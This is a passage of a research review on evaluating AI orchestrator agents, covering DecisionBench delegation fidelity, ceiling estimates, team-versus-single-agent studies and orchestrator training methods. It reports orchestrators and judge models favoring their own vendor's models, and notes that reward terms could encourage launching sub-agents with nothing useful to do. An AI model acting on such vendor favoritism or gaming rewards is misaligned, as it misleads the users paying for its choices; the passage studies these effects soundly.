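Orchestrators chose best when they could look up profiles and had no descriptions in the prompt. The other three informed conditions offered the same look-up tool, so adding a list to the prompt apparently made the choices worse. DecisionBench suggests that a model has to weigh what it reads when it looks up a profile, but tends to react to familiar names when it is given a list. This would also fit the poor result for reputations, though 7.5% is close enough to the 10% expected from random choice that the difference could be due to chance.

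The evidence for look-up is weaker than it looks in the table. The 29.5% is 36 delegations out of 122, with a 95% interval of roughly 22% to 38%. That is clearly above the 14.2% without information, but the lead over pass rates in the prompt could be due to chance. A few orchestrators also made most of the delegations, so the real uncertainty is larger. In the look-up condition, orchestrators received not only profiles but also advice to delegate when a peer had a materially higher pass rate and the gain was worth the cost. That advice alone may have improved their choices.

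With look-up, the average GAIA task cost $0.199 instead of $0.211 and took 79 seconds instead of 105. The orchestrators also delegated less than half as often, so the savings may not have come from choosing better peers.

### Two orchestrators that went opposite ways

The averages are flat, but individual models differ widely. Gemini 3 Flash scored 40.6 on GAIA without information and 57.1 with look-up only, a gain of 22 tasks out of 133. With pass rates in the prompt it gained 9.8 points, and with reputations it gained nothing. Its fidelity@1 was 11% without information, 4% with reputations, 14% with pass rates and 33% with look-up. The conditions fall in roughly the same order on both measures, as expected if better choices help a model that delegates a lot. But the sizes of the changes don't match very well, since with pass rates fidelity rose by three points and the score by nearly ten.

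Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 31.6 on GAIA without information and 4.5 to 6.8 points lower in all four conditions with information. The developers interpret this to mean that information can't help an orchestrator that is poor at telling its peers apart.

Luck may account for some of this. Sonnet 4.6's losses amount to six to nine tasks, and all four comparisons share the same uninformed run, so a lucky result in that run would make every other condition look worse. Gemini 3 Flash's gain is the largest of 132 such differences in the experiment, and the largest of many noisy differences is usually an overestimate. Single runs may also be unreliable. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) repeated sessions of coding-agent teams with the same model. The results agreed closely on a task that dictated how the team had to work, but on a task that left this open, 13 of 27 measurements differed significantly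 between sessions.

### What same-vendor preference shows

GPT-5.5 delegated to GPT-5.4, its vendor's other model, 19 times in 52 delegations, which is 3.65 times the chance rate of about five. DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.85 times), DeepSeek V4 Flash (1.53) and Gemini 3 Flash (1.48) also chose their own vendors' models more often than chance predicts. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so less often (0.70), and the Anthropic models were near the chance rate. The DeepSeek V4 Pro figure is weak evidence because it comes from only five same-vendor delegations out of 27.

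GPT-5.5's preference for GPT-5.4 is too strong to be chance, but it isn't necessarily a bias. The chance rate is calculated as if all ten peers were equally good and equally cheap. If GPT-5.4 was the sensible choice for those jobs, an impartial orchestrator would have called it often too.

Other experiments deal with this problem better. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) had four models judge the same customer-service dialogues and compared each judge's scores with those of the other three, so a better dialogue would look better to all of them. Every judge still favored its own model family most. GPT-5 had the weakest preference, though it is an older relative of the model with the strongest preference in DecisionBench. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) studied agents that pick products, hotels or papers from different websites. Hiding the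 source weakened the agents' preferences, and relabelling an item with a favored source made them choose it more often. The same method would work for delegation. An evaluator could swap the vendor names on the peer profiles and see whether GPT-5.5's choices follow the name or the profile.

### Which delegations count toward fidelity

The fidelity figures cover only about a third of all delegations. The table above has 1,171 scored delegations, out of about 3,300 in the whole experiment, estimated by multiplying each condition's delegation rates by its number of tasks. The same-vendor counts for Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash alone come to 1,188, which is more than the total scored.

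The likely reason is that the software needs a labelled step before the call. It gives no skill label to calls to peers or to an orchestrator's early remarks on a GAIA task, so when an orchestrator delegates at once, there is no label to rank the peers by. If this is the reason, fidelity mostly leaves out cases in which the orchestrator decided from the start that a peer should do the job.

The labels are a bigger problem. In the four informed conditions, 688 of the 832 scored delegations, or 83%, have the label for calling tools in the right format. The software assigns this label by default to any tool call that doesn't look like a search or a calculation. The label also describes what the orchestrator had been doing, not what it asked the peer to do. If an orchestrator makes three ordinary tool calls and then asks a peer to reason through a puzzle, the software checks whether that peer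 is good at calling tools.

DecisionBench scores delegation choices mainly on tasks where the choice of peer matters least. On the 1,384 tasks in this category, where the main skill was tool format, information about peers changed the average score by at most 0.8 points in any condition. On the 85 tasks where the main skill was multi-step reasoning, look-up raised the average by 5.9 points, but none of the 832 scored delegations is labelled as multi-step reasoning.

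### Too few delegations to move the average

Even perfectly labelled choices could hardly have changed the task scores, because orchestrators in the look-up condition delegated only about 380 times over 4,675 tasks. If fidelity had risen by the same 15 points for all of these delegations, including the unlabelled ones, about 59 more would have gone to the top-ranked peer. If each of those had raised the chance of solving the task by 20 points, the average score would have risen by a quarter of a point. The regression could not detect an effect that small, since its 95% interval for this condition runs from −1.4 to +1.7 points.

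Orchestrators made only 89 delegations in 7,260 runs on τ-bench, which left almost nothing to measure. They rarely delegated because they were following the company policy that the suite gives them.

The flat scores are therefore not evidence for or against the view that the choice of sub-agent matters. DecisionBench shows that orchestrators can choose differently, but not how much, if at all, a better choice would help.

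### How much room the ceiling really leaves

The ceiling is 27 points above the actual score on GAIA (67.5 against 40.7), 15 on τ-bench (84.8 against 69.5) and 31 on BFCL (84.9 against 53.6). DecisionBench concludes that orchestration could be much better.

The developers say they assume that the orchestrator delegates the whole task in one call, always recognizes the main skill, and loses no information in writing the brief. They also assume that coordination adds no overhead and that the peer does as well as it did on the earlier tasks. When they assumed instead that peers would reach only 70% of their earlier pass rates, the gaps shrank to 15, 6 and 19 points. But delegation may not help at all. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent gain in accuracy from delegating search questions. When the answer depended on facts that the orchestrator didn't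 know, delegation could make accuracy substantially worse, while the same model did much better by using the search tool itself.

Much of the gap also has little to do with coordination. It is largest for weak models, such as MiniMax-M2.5, which scored 17 on GAIA and has a ceiling of 80. MiniMax-M2.5 could reach that ceiling just by routing each task to a stronger model. The ceiling isn't a strict upper limit either. MiniMax-M2.5 could perhaps exceed it by sending everything to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored about 93 on GAIA as an orchestrator, and the developers point out that splitting a task among several peers might also beat their figure.

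Noise pushes the ceiling up, though, because it is calculated by picking the peer with the best earlier pass rate and then using that same rate as the forecast. If ten peers all have a true pass rate of 75% and each is tested on 34 tasks, the best measured rate will be about 86% on average, purely by luck, and the ceiling will be 11 points too high. Chen (2026) proves in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* that when the test runs are independent, the best of several measured success rates is, on average, either right or too high. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports a ceiling for choosing how many answers to sample for each science problem. It was 14 points above the baseline for one model and 17 for another, and one check put the overstatement at 4 to 5 points.

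A standard remedy is to pick the best peer on one half of the earlier tasks and compute its pass rate on the other half.

Router researchers have also measured how much of such a gap a router can close. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) compared the best single model in a pool of eight small ones with an "oracle" that counts a question as solved if any of the eight gets it right. The oracle scored 9.7 to 30.7 points higher on four benchmarks. The best router that chose a model from the question alone recovered only 7.5% to 14.4% of that lead.

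Those percentages don't transfer directly to DecisionBench. The oracle knows which model got each question right, and no real router can know that. DecisionBench's ceiling uses only average pass rates by skill, so if the rates were accurate and the skill were obvious in advance, an orchestrator could reach it by looking up the best model for each skill in a table. In practice the software identifies a task's main skill only from the finished run. An orchestrator does have an advantage over a router, because it can try a problem, get stuck and then decide which model to ask. A router must choose before seeing any attempt at an answer. *The Routing Plateau* (2026), a comparison of 21 routing methods, attributes to this restriction the fact that they all level off far below the oracle, and suggests giving routers evidence from a first attempt.

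### Grading against an ideal plan

Ding and colleagues also grade delegations from the record, but they compare them with an annotated plan for each task, which specifies when to start sub-agents, which types to use, and which parts of the task to give them. They report how often a model fails to delegate when the plan calls for it, and how often it delegates when the plan doesn't. GPT-5.6 Sol missed only 7.8% of the tasks that needed sub-agents, but also used sub-agents on 93.5% of those that didn't. Kimi K3 delegated less, missing 50.5% of the tasks that needed sub-agents and using them unnecessarily on 16.8% of the others.

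A "hit score" then measures how well the delegated jobs match the planned ones. It is the harmonic mean of the share of delegated jobs that were in the plan and the share of planned jobs that the orchestrator delegated. If a plan has four jobs and the orchestrator delegates six, three of them in the plan, the shares are 3/6 and 3/4, and the hit score is 60%.

Ding and colleagues also tested the effect of nearly perfect delegation, which DecisionBench did not. They gave DeepSeek V4 Flash the ideal plan for each task, which raised its hit score from 27.1% to 92.5% with the same types of sub-agent. Even so, on the tasks it delegated, it succeeded about as often as a single agent. On the tasks it solved, it needed about 13% fewer steps but cost more than three times as much.

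The design of the plans explains this result better than rare delegation, which can't be the cause because the model used sub-agents on 88 tasks. The annotators designed the plans to allow as much parallel work as possible and to keep bulky material out of the orchestrator's context. Such plans are ideal for speed, which is where the improvement came. Perhaps these tasks fail for other reasons, such as a sub-agent's errors, that no assignment of jobs can fix.

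Differences between models point the same way. Across the eight models that Ding and colleagues tested, the correlation between the hit score and the gain in success over a single agent is about 0.48, but it falls to 0.14 without MiniMax M3, which did badly on both. Kimi K3 had the third-lowest hit score, 34.1%, but the largest gain. It solved 11 more tasks than it did alone and was the only model to improve on success, steps and cost together. It ranks fourth on the overall index because Ding and colleagues multiply the average gain by the hit score.

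### Is a process measure worth reporting if it doesn't predict outcomes?

One view is that a process measure belongs in an appendix until it is shown to predict something users care about. Such a measure compares an orchestrator's decisions with somebody's idea of good decisions, and if following that idea doesn't produce better work, the idea may be wrong. Kimi K3 lost its place in the ranking for disagreeing with the annotators, even though it got better results than any model that agreed with them more. Developers who train models to score well on such a measure would be teaching them to imitate the annotators' plan. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) comes close to this rule by choosing coordination measures that cover relationships with performance found in earlier work.

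Outcome scores are often too coarse to detect a real difference. DecisionBench could not have detected an improvement of a quarter of a point, yet the same improvement might matter a great deal in a system that delegates fifty times per task. A good outcome can also hide poor coordination. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) uses the term "illusory coordination" for systems that answer accurately although their agents ignore each other's messages or stray from their roles. Such a system might fail on tasks that one agent can't solve alone. Some decisions also matter whatever the score. A company paying for the sub-agents would want to know if its orchestrator favored one vendor, or if file permissions were excessive, as in ClawArena-Team. Microsoft's benchmark of agents that schedule meetings and negotiate purchases scores due diligence separately from the outcome.

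The second answer makes the stronger case for reporting process measures, and the first makes the stronger case for keeping them out of the overall score. Fidelity@1 can help show that a list of reputations leads orchestrators to poor choices, but it shouldn't be used to rank orchestrators, particularly when it covers a third of the delegations and ranks the peers by the wrong skill in an unknown number of them.

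An experiment could settle whether fidelity deserves more weight. The developers could take the delegations in which an orchestrator passed over the top-ranked peer, send the same brief to that peer, and let the orchestrator finish the task with the new answer. Ren and colleagues did something similar when they added one missing transfer to each plan, and real scores rose. If scores rose here too, fidelity would measure something that affects results, and the size of the rise would show how much a wrong choice lowers the score.

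## Comparisons between a team and a single agent

Even a sensible delegation can leave the user worse off than if one agent had done the whole task. To find out whether a team is worth having, an evaluator runs a model alone and as the orchestrator of a team, on the same tasks, and subtracts one score from the other:

G(m) = Q(m; P, H, T, B) − S(m; T, B₀)

Here *S* is the single-agent baseline, the score of *m* working alone with budget *B₀*. *G* is the net gain from orchestrating, which is the benefits of a team, such as parallel work, minus the losses from problems such as vague briefs and duplicated searches. *G* excludes the money and time spent, which evaluators usually report alongside it.

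A developer needs this number to decide between a team and a single agent, but it is much less useful for choosing which model should lead the team.

### Why the gain can't rank orchestrators

In most of these comparisons, each model directs copies of itself, so changing the orchestrator also changes the sub-agents. If pool 1 consists of copies of model 1 and pool 2 of copies of model 2, the additive model gives an expected gap between the two teams of

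(α₁ − α₂) + (β₁ − β₂) + (γ₁₁ − γ₂₂)

More runs make this sum more precise, but they don't separate the orchestrators' contribution (α) from the sub-agents' (β). Subtracting the solo scores doesn't help, because those differ too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that model X scores 60 alone and 75 with copies of itself, while model Y scores 85 alone and 90 with copies. X gains 15 points and Y gains only 5, but Y might still score 85 when orchestrating X's sub-agents, ten points more than X does, and we couldn't tell that from these four scores. Anthropic's experiment with Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 avoided this problem by giving both orchestrators the same Sonnet sub-agents.

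Published results on BrowseComp fit this worry. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 83.7% alone and 86.6% with a team, according to Anthropic. A table in the magazine R&D World (2026) gives 84.3% and 88.5% for Opus 4.8, and 88.0% and 93.3% for the more capable Mythos 5. Mythos 5 has the highest team score and the largest gain, but it also has the highest score alone. If its sub-agents were copies of itself, their better searching could explain both the team score and the gain.

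### Web applications built alone and in teams

In *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (October 2026), the AI benchmarking company Vals AI had GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each build 50 web applications from written specifications, alone and with a team, at medium and maximum reasoning effort. When leading a team, a model could run up to five sub-agents at once. Browser agents then clicked through each application, and its score was the share of tests it passed. Each of the eight setups ran once.

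| Model and effort | Score alone | Score with team | Gain (95% interval) | Cost per app, alone and team | Median minutes, alone and team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Sol, medium | 77.6 | 84.9 | +7.3 (2.3 to 12.4) | $1.22, $3.07 | 12.4, 11.9 |
| GPT 6 Sol, maximum | 89.0 | 90.4 | +1.4 (−1.7 to 4.5) | $4.82, $8.54 | 38.4, 27.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5 | 91.2 | −0.3 (−3.2 to 2.5) | $4.08, $9.10 | 20.3, 26.6 |
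| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8 | 93.2 | +3.4 (−1.4 to 8.3) | $23.77, $122 | 74.7, 174.1 |

The extra cost of a team was smallest for Sol at maximum effort (1.8 times the single agent's cost) and largest for Opus at maximum effort (5.1 times). Of the four differences in score, only Sol's gain at medium effort is statistically significant (p = 0.005), and it would remain so after correcting for four comparisons. The other three results don't rule out a benefit from using a team. The interval for Opus at maximum effort, for example, includes a gain of eight points.

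Most of the extra cost came from cached input, which is text the model has already processed and the harness resends with every call. Each sub-agent carries its own copy of the specification and its own working notes. At maximum effort, Opus's sub-agents read a median of 224 million cached tokens per application and the orchestrator another 17 million, compared with 55 million for the single agent.

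As an orchestrator, Sol split the application among parallel sub-agents within the first few minutes and tested the result itself. Opus usually began by writing a shared contract for how the parts would fit together, then sent out builders and testers in successive waves, which explains why its teams were slower than its single agents. Sol's teams saved time and had the only clear gain, but this isn't enough to show that Sol is the better orchestrator. Opus had much less room to improve at medium effort, where its single agent already passed 91.5% of the tests. Sol's team at medium effort had 33% fewer failures than its single agent, and so did Opus's team at maximum effort, although Opus's gain was smaller in points and uncertain. Which model gained more depends on the effort level and on whether the evaluator counts points or failures.

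Both orchestrators received a short instruction to split the work, delegate the parts, and then integrate and verify the result. The prompts were otherwise identical, so the single agents presumably weren't reminded to verify their work, and some of Sol's gain could come from that reminder. Because the orchestrators were told to delegate, the study doesn't test whether either model would have chosen to.

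A stronger model working alone can be better value than a team. On Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench leaderboard*, Claude Fable 5.2 alone scores 93.8% at $22 per application, about the same score as Opus 5.5's team, which cost $122. The comparison is rough because the leaderboard uses a different harness, which can greatly affect cost. For example, GPT 6 Sol costs $26.36 there and scores 87.8%, while in the October study its maximum-effort single agent achieved a similar score for less than a fifth of that cost.

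### Equal budgets

Suppose a team uses five times as many tokens as a single agent and scores ten points higher. The single agent could have used five times as many tokens too, by reasoning for longer, checking its work, or starting over several times and keeping the best attempt. A fair test of the team therefore gives both the same budget:

G_B(m) = Q(m; P, H, T, B) − S(m; T, B)

A single agent can succeed much more often if it is allowed to retry. If it has a 60% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, and a reliable test picks out a correct answer, it succeeds 1 − 0.4² = 84% of the time with two attempts and 99% of the time with five. Real gains are smaller, because few tasks come with a perfect test and an agent tends to fail the same hard tasks again. Still, an 80% score from a five-agent team is weak evidence that coordination helps if the team is compared only with a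 single attempt by one agent.

The Vals AI figures allow a rough comparison at equal cost. Sol's medium-effort team cost $3.07 per application. Vals AI did not run a single agent at that price, but it ran one at $1.22 that scored 77.6 and one at $4.82 that scored 89.0. A straight line between them gives about 83.5 at $3.07, and a line on a logarithmic cost scale gives about 85.3. The team's score of 84.9 falls between these two estimates, so the one significant gain in the study more or less disappears at equal cost.

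The team does better for a user who cares about waiting time. At medium effort, it scored seven points higher than the single agent and took about as long, 11.9 minutes compared with 12.4. Evaluators have to decide whether to hold dollars, tokens, model calls or minutes equal, because each choice can give a different result.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect single agents to do well. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, base their argument on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* all the material available, and *M* the messages that sub-agents write after reading it. If the messages depend only on *C*, then

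I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. Summarizing can lose clues to the answer but can't create any, so an agent that reads everything has at least as much to go on as an orchestrator that reads only summaries. In their experiments, single agents matched or beat teams at questions that require several linked facts, when both had the same number of reasoning tokens.

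The argument assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of what it reads. Tran and Kiela accept that teams become competitive when a single agent uses its context poorly. This agrees with OrchBench's simulations, in which teams helped most when contexts were small. The inequality also compares two ways of using the same material, so it does not cover a team whose parallel searchers find pages that a single agent would never have reached.

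Some gains from orchestration remain when a single agent gets a larger budget. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), which studies agents that answer questions from data, orchestration made GPT-5.5 use 4 to 16 times as many model calls per task. To check whether the extra calls explained the improvement, the paper also tests two single-agent versions. In one, the harness rejected a final answer if the agent had not yet run any action. In the other, it also rejected every answer until the agent had made as many calls as the orchestrated system had on that task. Neither version closed much of the gap. The paper's explanation is that an orchestrator requests specific evidence that its sub-agents must return, and that GPT-5.5 doesn't impose this structure on itself even when it has enough calls.

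This is evidence against the view that teams do better only because they use a larger budget, but forcing an agent to continue is a poor way to use the extra calls. An agent that would otherwise have stopped may fill them with unnecessary work. Several fresh attempts with the same total number of calls might have worked better.

*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), a study of simulated customer service, has a better control. Besides an ordinary single agent, it tests one that follows the team's cycle of planning and reviewing in a single context, on the team's budget. If that agent does as well as the team, the procedure was useful but the extra agents were not. If the team still does better, using separate agents probably has a benefit beyond the procedure.

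### Claude Opus 5 in teams

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 compares single agents with teams at several budgets. The comparison used two harnesses, and every agent in both was a copy of Opus 5 with a limit of 1 million tokens.

Both resemble harnesses from its tests of Opus 4.8. The first is a team of five or ten equals with one designated lead. All can see the full task, have the same tools and can message each other. In the second, a lead can start any number of sub-agents and keep working while they run. Each sub-agent sees only the lead's brief. The second harness is closer to orchestration as defined here, because a bad brief does far less harm when every agent can read the original task, as in the first.

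On BrowseComp, the ten-agent team scored 93.6%, 3.1 points above the best single agent. The lead agent with sub-agents scored 2.8 points above a single agent that could use up to 10 million tokens. Ten agents with 1 million tokens each have the same total limit as that single agent, so this comparison is much closer to an equal budget than one with an ordinary single run. But they may not use the same number of tokens. Anthropic's cost chart shows both cost and score rising with the number of agents, and Anthropic says that teams reach a given score sooner but cost more.

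The five-agent team was 5.6 times as fast as the same 10-million-token single agent, and the ten-agent team was 5.9 times as fast, so doubling the team saved almost no further time. The five agents together could use only half as many tokens as the single agent, so they may have been more than five times as fast because they did less work in total.

The times are calculated, not read off a clock. For each agent *a*, Anthropic divided the input and output tokens by fixed processing speeds and added the measured time that its tools took. The time for the whole task is that of the slowest agent:

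Latency = max over a of (input_a / r_in + output_a / r_out + tools_a)

Here r_in and r_out are the fixed speeds. Using fixed speeds removes the effects of busy servers and different hardware, which have nothing to do with how the team is organized. But the formula could also leave out time the lead spends waiting. Suppose a lead plans for two minutes, its sub-agents each work for ten, and the lead then takes three minutes to combine the results. The user waits 15 minutes, but the formula gives ten, because the lead's own work takes five minutes and each sub-agent's takes ten. This changes if the time the lead spends waiting for messages counts as tool time, which Anthropic doesn't specify.

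The other benchmark, ProgramBench, gives agents a compiled program and its documentation and has them write code that behaves the same way. Anthropic used 166 of its 200 tasks, leaving out those where the original program did badly on the hidden tests. It graded the unfinished code at intervals to plot, for each harness, the average share of tests that would have been passed if all work had stopped at a given moment. The five-agent team was 2.2 times as fast as the single agent to reach a score of 0.6. The lead with sub-agents was mostly slower than the five-agent team and faster than the single agent, but ended with the highest score.

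Curves like these are more informative than a single pair of scores because a reader can compare the harnesses at any budget. Anthropic also plotted the scores against tokens, and attributes the time saved both to working in parallel and to using more tokens. The final ProgramBench scores don't compare equal budgets, since the team of five agents had five times the single agent's limit.

All these scores come from a pre-release configuration of Opus 5, with an effort setting that Anthropic has not released and without the usual safety classifiers. Anthropic recommends using them to compare the harnesses with each other, not to measure the released model.

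### One model as manager and workers

*GVS5H* (Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues, 2026) tests a simpler kind of team on 100 hard programming problems. The same model fills every role, starting with a fresh context, and the agents communicate through shared files. A manager writes a plan, and a first worker lists possible approaches without writing code. The manager then picks one task at a time, and a new worker does it and updates the solution and the notes. This continues for up to ten rounds. Because only one agent works at a time, none of the gain can come from working in parallel.

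The baseline is a single call to the same model. The table shows the five models that ran both in a team and as a single call in the main experiment, each five times.

| Model | One call | With manager | Gain | Cost of 100 problems, one call and manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 66.8 | 92.4 | +25.6 | $18.95, $47.82 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70.4 | 81.2 | +10.8 | $0.41, $1.50 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 84.2 | 93.0 | +8.8 | $2.73, $5.76 |
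| GPT-5.6 Terra | 80.8 | 88.0 | +7.2 | $3.41, $11.71 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 88.4 | 92.0 | +3.6 | $3.46, $15.43 |

Claude Fable 5 scored 90.4 in a single call, at a cost of $61.11 for the 100 problems. Qwen3.8 Flash Next with a manager scored slightly higher for less than a tenth of that cost, although the difference could be chance. This result is useful for choosing what to buy, but it doesn't compare the two models as orchestrators, because Fable 5 was too expensive to run with a manager.

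Five more models ran on an earlier version of the harness, mostly once per condition, and their results show how much the gain from adding a manager depends on the single-call baseline. With reasoning on, Kimi K3 scored 86 both with and without the manager. With reasoning off, the manager raised its score from 33 to 76. The same model was orchestrating both times, so the size of the gain reflects what the single call lacked more than Kimi K3's skill as a manager. Qwen3.6-35B with reasoning off dropped from 35 to 27 when the manager was added. In one case, its planning stage found the approach that had worked in the single call, rejected it as too error-prone, and chose a slower one.

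A team can clearly outperform a single agent overall and still fail some problems that the single agent solves. Over 500 attempts, GPT-5.6 Terra's manager solved 47 problems that the matching single call missed, and failed 11 that the single call solved.

Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues state that they did not compare the team and the single agent at equal numbers of tokens, and the manager used about three times as many output tokens on average. They did test a higher limit on one model, Qwen3.8-27B, whose single calls often reached the cap of 128,000 tokens. Raising the cap to 250,000 increased its score only from 66.8 to 70.0. Some of the longer calls became repetitive, and one repeated the same phrase 7,743 times. So a longer single chain of reasoning doesn't explain the 25.6-point gain.

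Several independent calls to Qwen3.8-27B might achieve most or all of the manager's gain over a single call. The manager cost about as much as two and a half single calls. A single call fails on a fraction 0.332 of the problems, so with a perfect test to pick the right answer, two independent calls would solve at most 1 − 0.332² = 89% of them, and three at most 96%. The true figures must be lower because the problems aren't equally hard. The output of every run is public, so anyone could count how often two or three of the single calls included a correct program.

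The manager also received test feedback that the single call did not. For 73 of the 100 problems, the harness ran each new program on the public example tests and reported the first failure to the manager. Part of the gain may come from this feedback, which a single agent could use just as well. Feedback is probably not the whole explanation, because the earlier version of the harness had no such tests and still raised Claude Opus 5's score from 88 to 95, though that result comes from one run.

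### Which tasks benefit from a team

A gain measured on one kind of task may not carry over to another. *MAS-Orchestra* (Ke, Ming and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called MASBench to study this. Most of its problems are artificial arithmetic puzzles, generated from a graph of dependent steps so that the experimenters can change one structural feature at a time. A small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, orchestrates copies of one sub-agent, and the single-agent baseline is that sub-agent working alone.

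| Feature | What increases | Team's gain with weak sub-agents (Qwen-2.5-7B) | Team's gain with strong sub-agents (GPT-OSS-120B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Length of the longest chain of dependent steps | No | Little or none |
| Horizon | Intermediate answers to carry forward | Yes | Little or none |
| Breadth | Earlier results that one step needs | Yes | Little or none |
| Parallel | Independent sub-problems | Yes | Little or none |
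| Robustness | Steps with a misleading note attached | Yes | Large |

Ke and colleagues conclude that teams help most when a sub-agent can do the parts of a problem but can't reliably handle the whole. A long chain of steps is hard to divide among agents, and a strong model can manage tasks with other structures by itself. The Vals AI results fit this pattern, since the only significant gain was in the setup with the lowest solo score.

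The exception is the robustness problems, in which each step comes with a note giving a wrong answer, preceded by a warning to verify it. The single agent tended to accept the notes and scored almost zero, while the team kept much of its accuracy, sometimes by adding an agent to settle contradictions.

The comparison gave the team two advantages, however. Ke and colleagues trained the orchestrator on each type of problem, including 3,000 problems with misleading notes, but did not train the single agent, which might also have learned to ignore the notes. The team also had more room to reason. By default, each sub-agent was limited to 512 tokens, so a team of three had three times as much room as the single agent. The team's advantage on problems with misleading notes persisted when the limit rose to 120,000 tokens, so the single agent's lack of room is unlikely to explain it.

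On more realistic tasks, the benefit of using a team also depends on the task's structure. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026) compares teams with a matched single agent, using three models, listed here from least to most able. On WideSearch, where the searches are largely independent, the teams scored 0.079, 0.063 and 0.028 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. On WorkBench, they scored 0.005, 0.086 and 0.014 lower, which the paper attributes to information lost as agents passed it on. On a travel-planning benchmark, the teams' gains were 0.011, 0.183 and 0.028, so gains don't always shrink as models improve.

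A team sometimes outscores a single agent because it finishes more tasks, not because it does them better. *ST-Bench* (Cheng and Dong, 2026) compared ten versions of automatically designed teams with single agents on scientific data analysis, all running GPT-5. Nine of the ten beat the cheapest single agent, and the best scored nearly three times as high but took about four times as long. Most of the gain came from producing a realistic number for more of the questions. When both the teams and the single agent produced one, the quality was similar. A cheaper workflow got most of the benefit for less than twice the cost, so an orchestrator that spends four times as much to finish the same questions has not necessarily coordinated better.

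## Training or instructing the orchestrator alone

Developers can also improve only a team's orchestrator, by training the model to orchestrate or giving it better instructions, and compare the team's scores before and after. The old and new versions of the orchestrator start from the same knowledge, unlike Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a difference in the team's scores is better evidence about orchestration.

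These experiments bear on whether orchestrating is a skill of its own or general ability under another name. The argument for a separate skill has four premises:

1. A team scores higher when its developers train or instruct only the orchestrator and keep the pool, harness, tasks and budget the same.
2. The orchestrator doesn't achieve this by doing more of the work itself.
3. The gain carries over to sub-agents and tasks that were not part of the training.
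4. Models that solve problems better don't reliably orchestrate better.

Several small models successfully direct much larger ones, which seems to support the argument. The main objection is that the small models usually train with the same sub-agents they lead in the tests, so they may have learned about those particular sub-agents instead of how to orchestrate.

### How the training works

*Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) describes the Conductor, a model with 7 billion parameters trained at the Japanese company Sakana AI. It can delegate to seven sub-agents: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and three open models, one of which is included both with and without reasoning. The Conductor reads a question and writes its whole plan at once, as three lists that specify which sub-agent does each step, what instruction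 it gets, and which earlier results it can see. For one programming problem, the Conductor told one model to develop an algorithm and another to implement it in Python. A plan has at most five steps, and the last sub-agent's output is the answer, so the Conductor splits and delegates the work but doesn't combine the results.

A plan earns a reward of 0 if the software can't read it, 0.5 if it runs but gives a wrong answer, and 1 if the answer is right. The Conductor writes 64 plans for each training question, and the training method compares each plan's reward *r* with the others:

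A = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes plans with a positive A more likely and plans with a negative A less likely. If 16 of the 64 plans succeed and the rest run but fail, the mean is 0.625, so each success gets an A of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Training used about 51,000 plans in total.

*Trinity* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), also from Sakana AI, uses the same seven sub-agents with a much smaller orchestrator. A model with 0.6 billion parameters reads the question and the work so far, but the system discards any text it writes. A small added layer, the head, turns the model's internal state into ten numbers, one for each sub-agent and one for each of three roles. The chosen sub-agent plans as a "thinker", solves as a "worker", or checks the current answer as a "verifier". The run ends when a verifier accepts the answer or after five turns.

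Trinity's training adjusts fewer than 20,000 numbers by an evolutionary method. Each round creates about 32 slightly different versions of the orchestrator, runs each one 16 times, and averages the more successful ones to get the starting point for the next round.

*ToolOrchestra* trains Qwen3-8B to act as an orchestrator. The resulting model, Orchestrator-8B, works for up to 50 turns. In each turn, it reasons about what it has so far, calls one tool and receives the result. The tools include web search, a code interpreter and other models, such as GPT-5.

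Orchestrator-8B receives a reward only when its answer is correct. The reward is a weighted sum of correctness, low cost, speed and use of the tools the user prefers, each scaled from 0 to 1 across the attempts at a task. Suppose one attempt succeeds for $0.10, another succeeds for $0.50, and a third fails for $0.10. With a weight of 1 for correctness and 0.5 for cost, the rewards are 1.5, 1 and 0. The available tools and their prices vary between training tasks, so the model can't rely on one fixed set.

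Moonshot AI trained an orchestrator on a larger scale for Agent Swarm, the multi-agent mode of its model Kimi K2.5. According to the technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), training updated only the orchestrator, while the sub-agents ran on fixed earlier checkpoints. Moonshot AI gives two reasons for this. Training all the agents together is unstable, and the final answer is a poor guide to which agents did well, because a team can succeed despite a bad sub-agent or fail despite several good ones.

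The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_performance

The reward has three parts. The first rewards the orchestrator for starting sub-agents, because in training it can settle into doing everything itself. That reward alone would encourage it to start sub-agents with nothing useful to do, so the second part rewards it when sub-agents finish their jobs. The third part scores the result. The weights λ on the first two parts fall to zero during training, leaving only the score for the result.

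Moonshot AI also limits the "critical steps" of a run, where *t* numbers the stages and *i* the sub-agents in a stage:

Critical steps = Σₜ (S_main,t + maxᵢ S_sub,i,t)

If the orchestrator takes one step to start three sub-agents, and they take 4, 5 and 20 steps, the stage counts as 21 steps. If they split the same 29 steps into 10, 10 and 9, it counts as 11. The orchestrator therefore benefits from dividing work evenly, but not from adding sub-agents that don't shorten the longest job.

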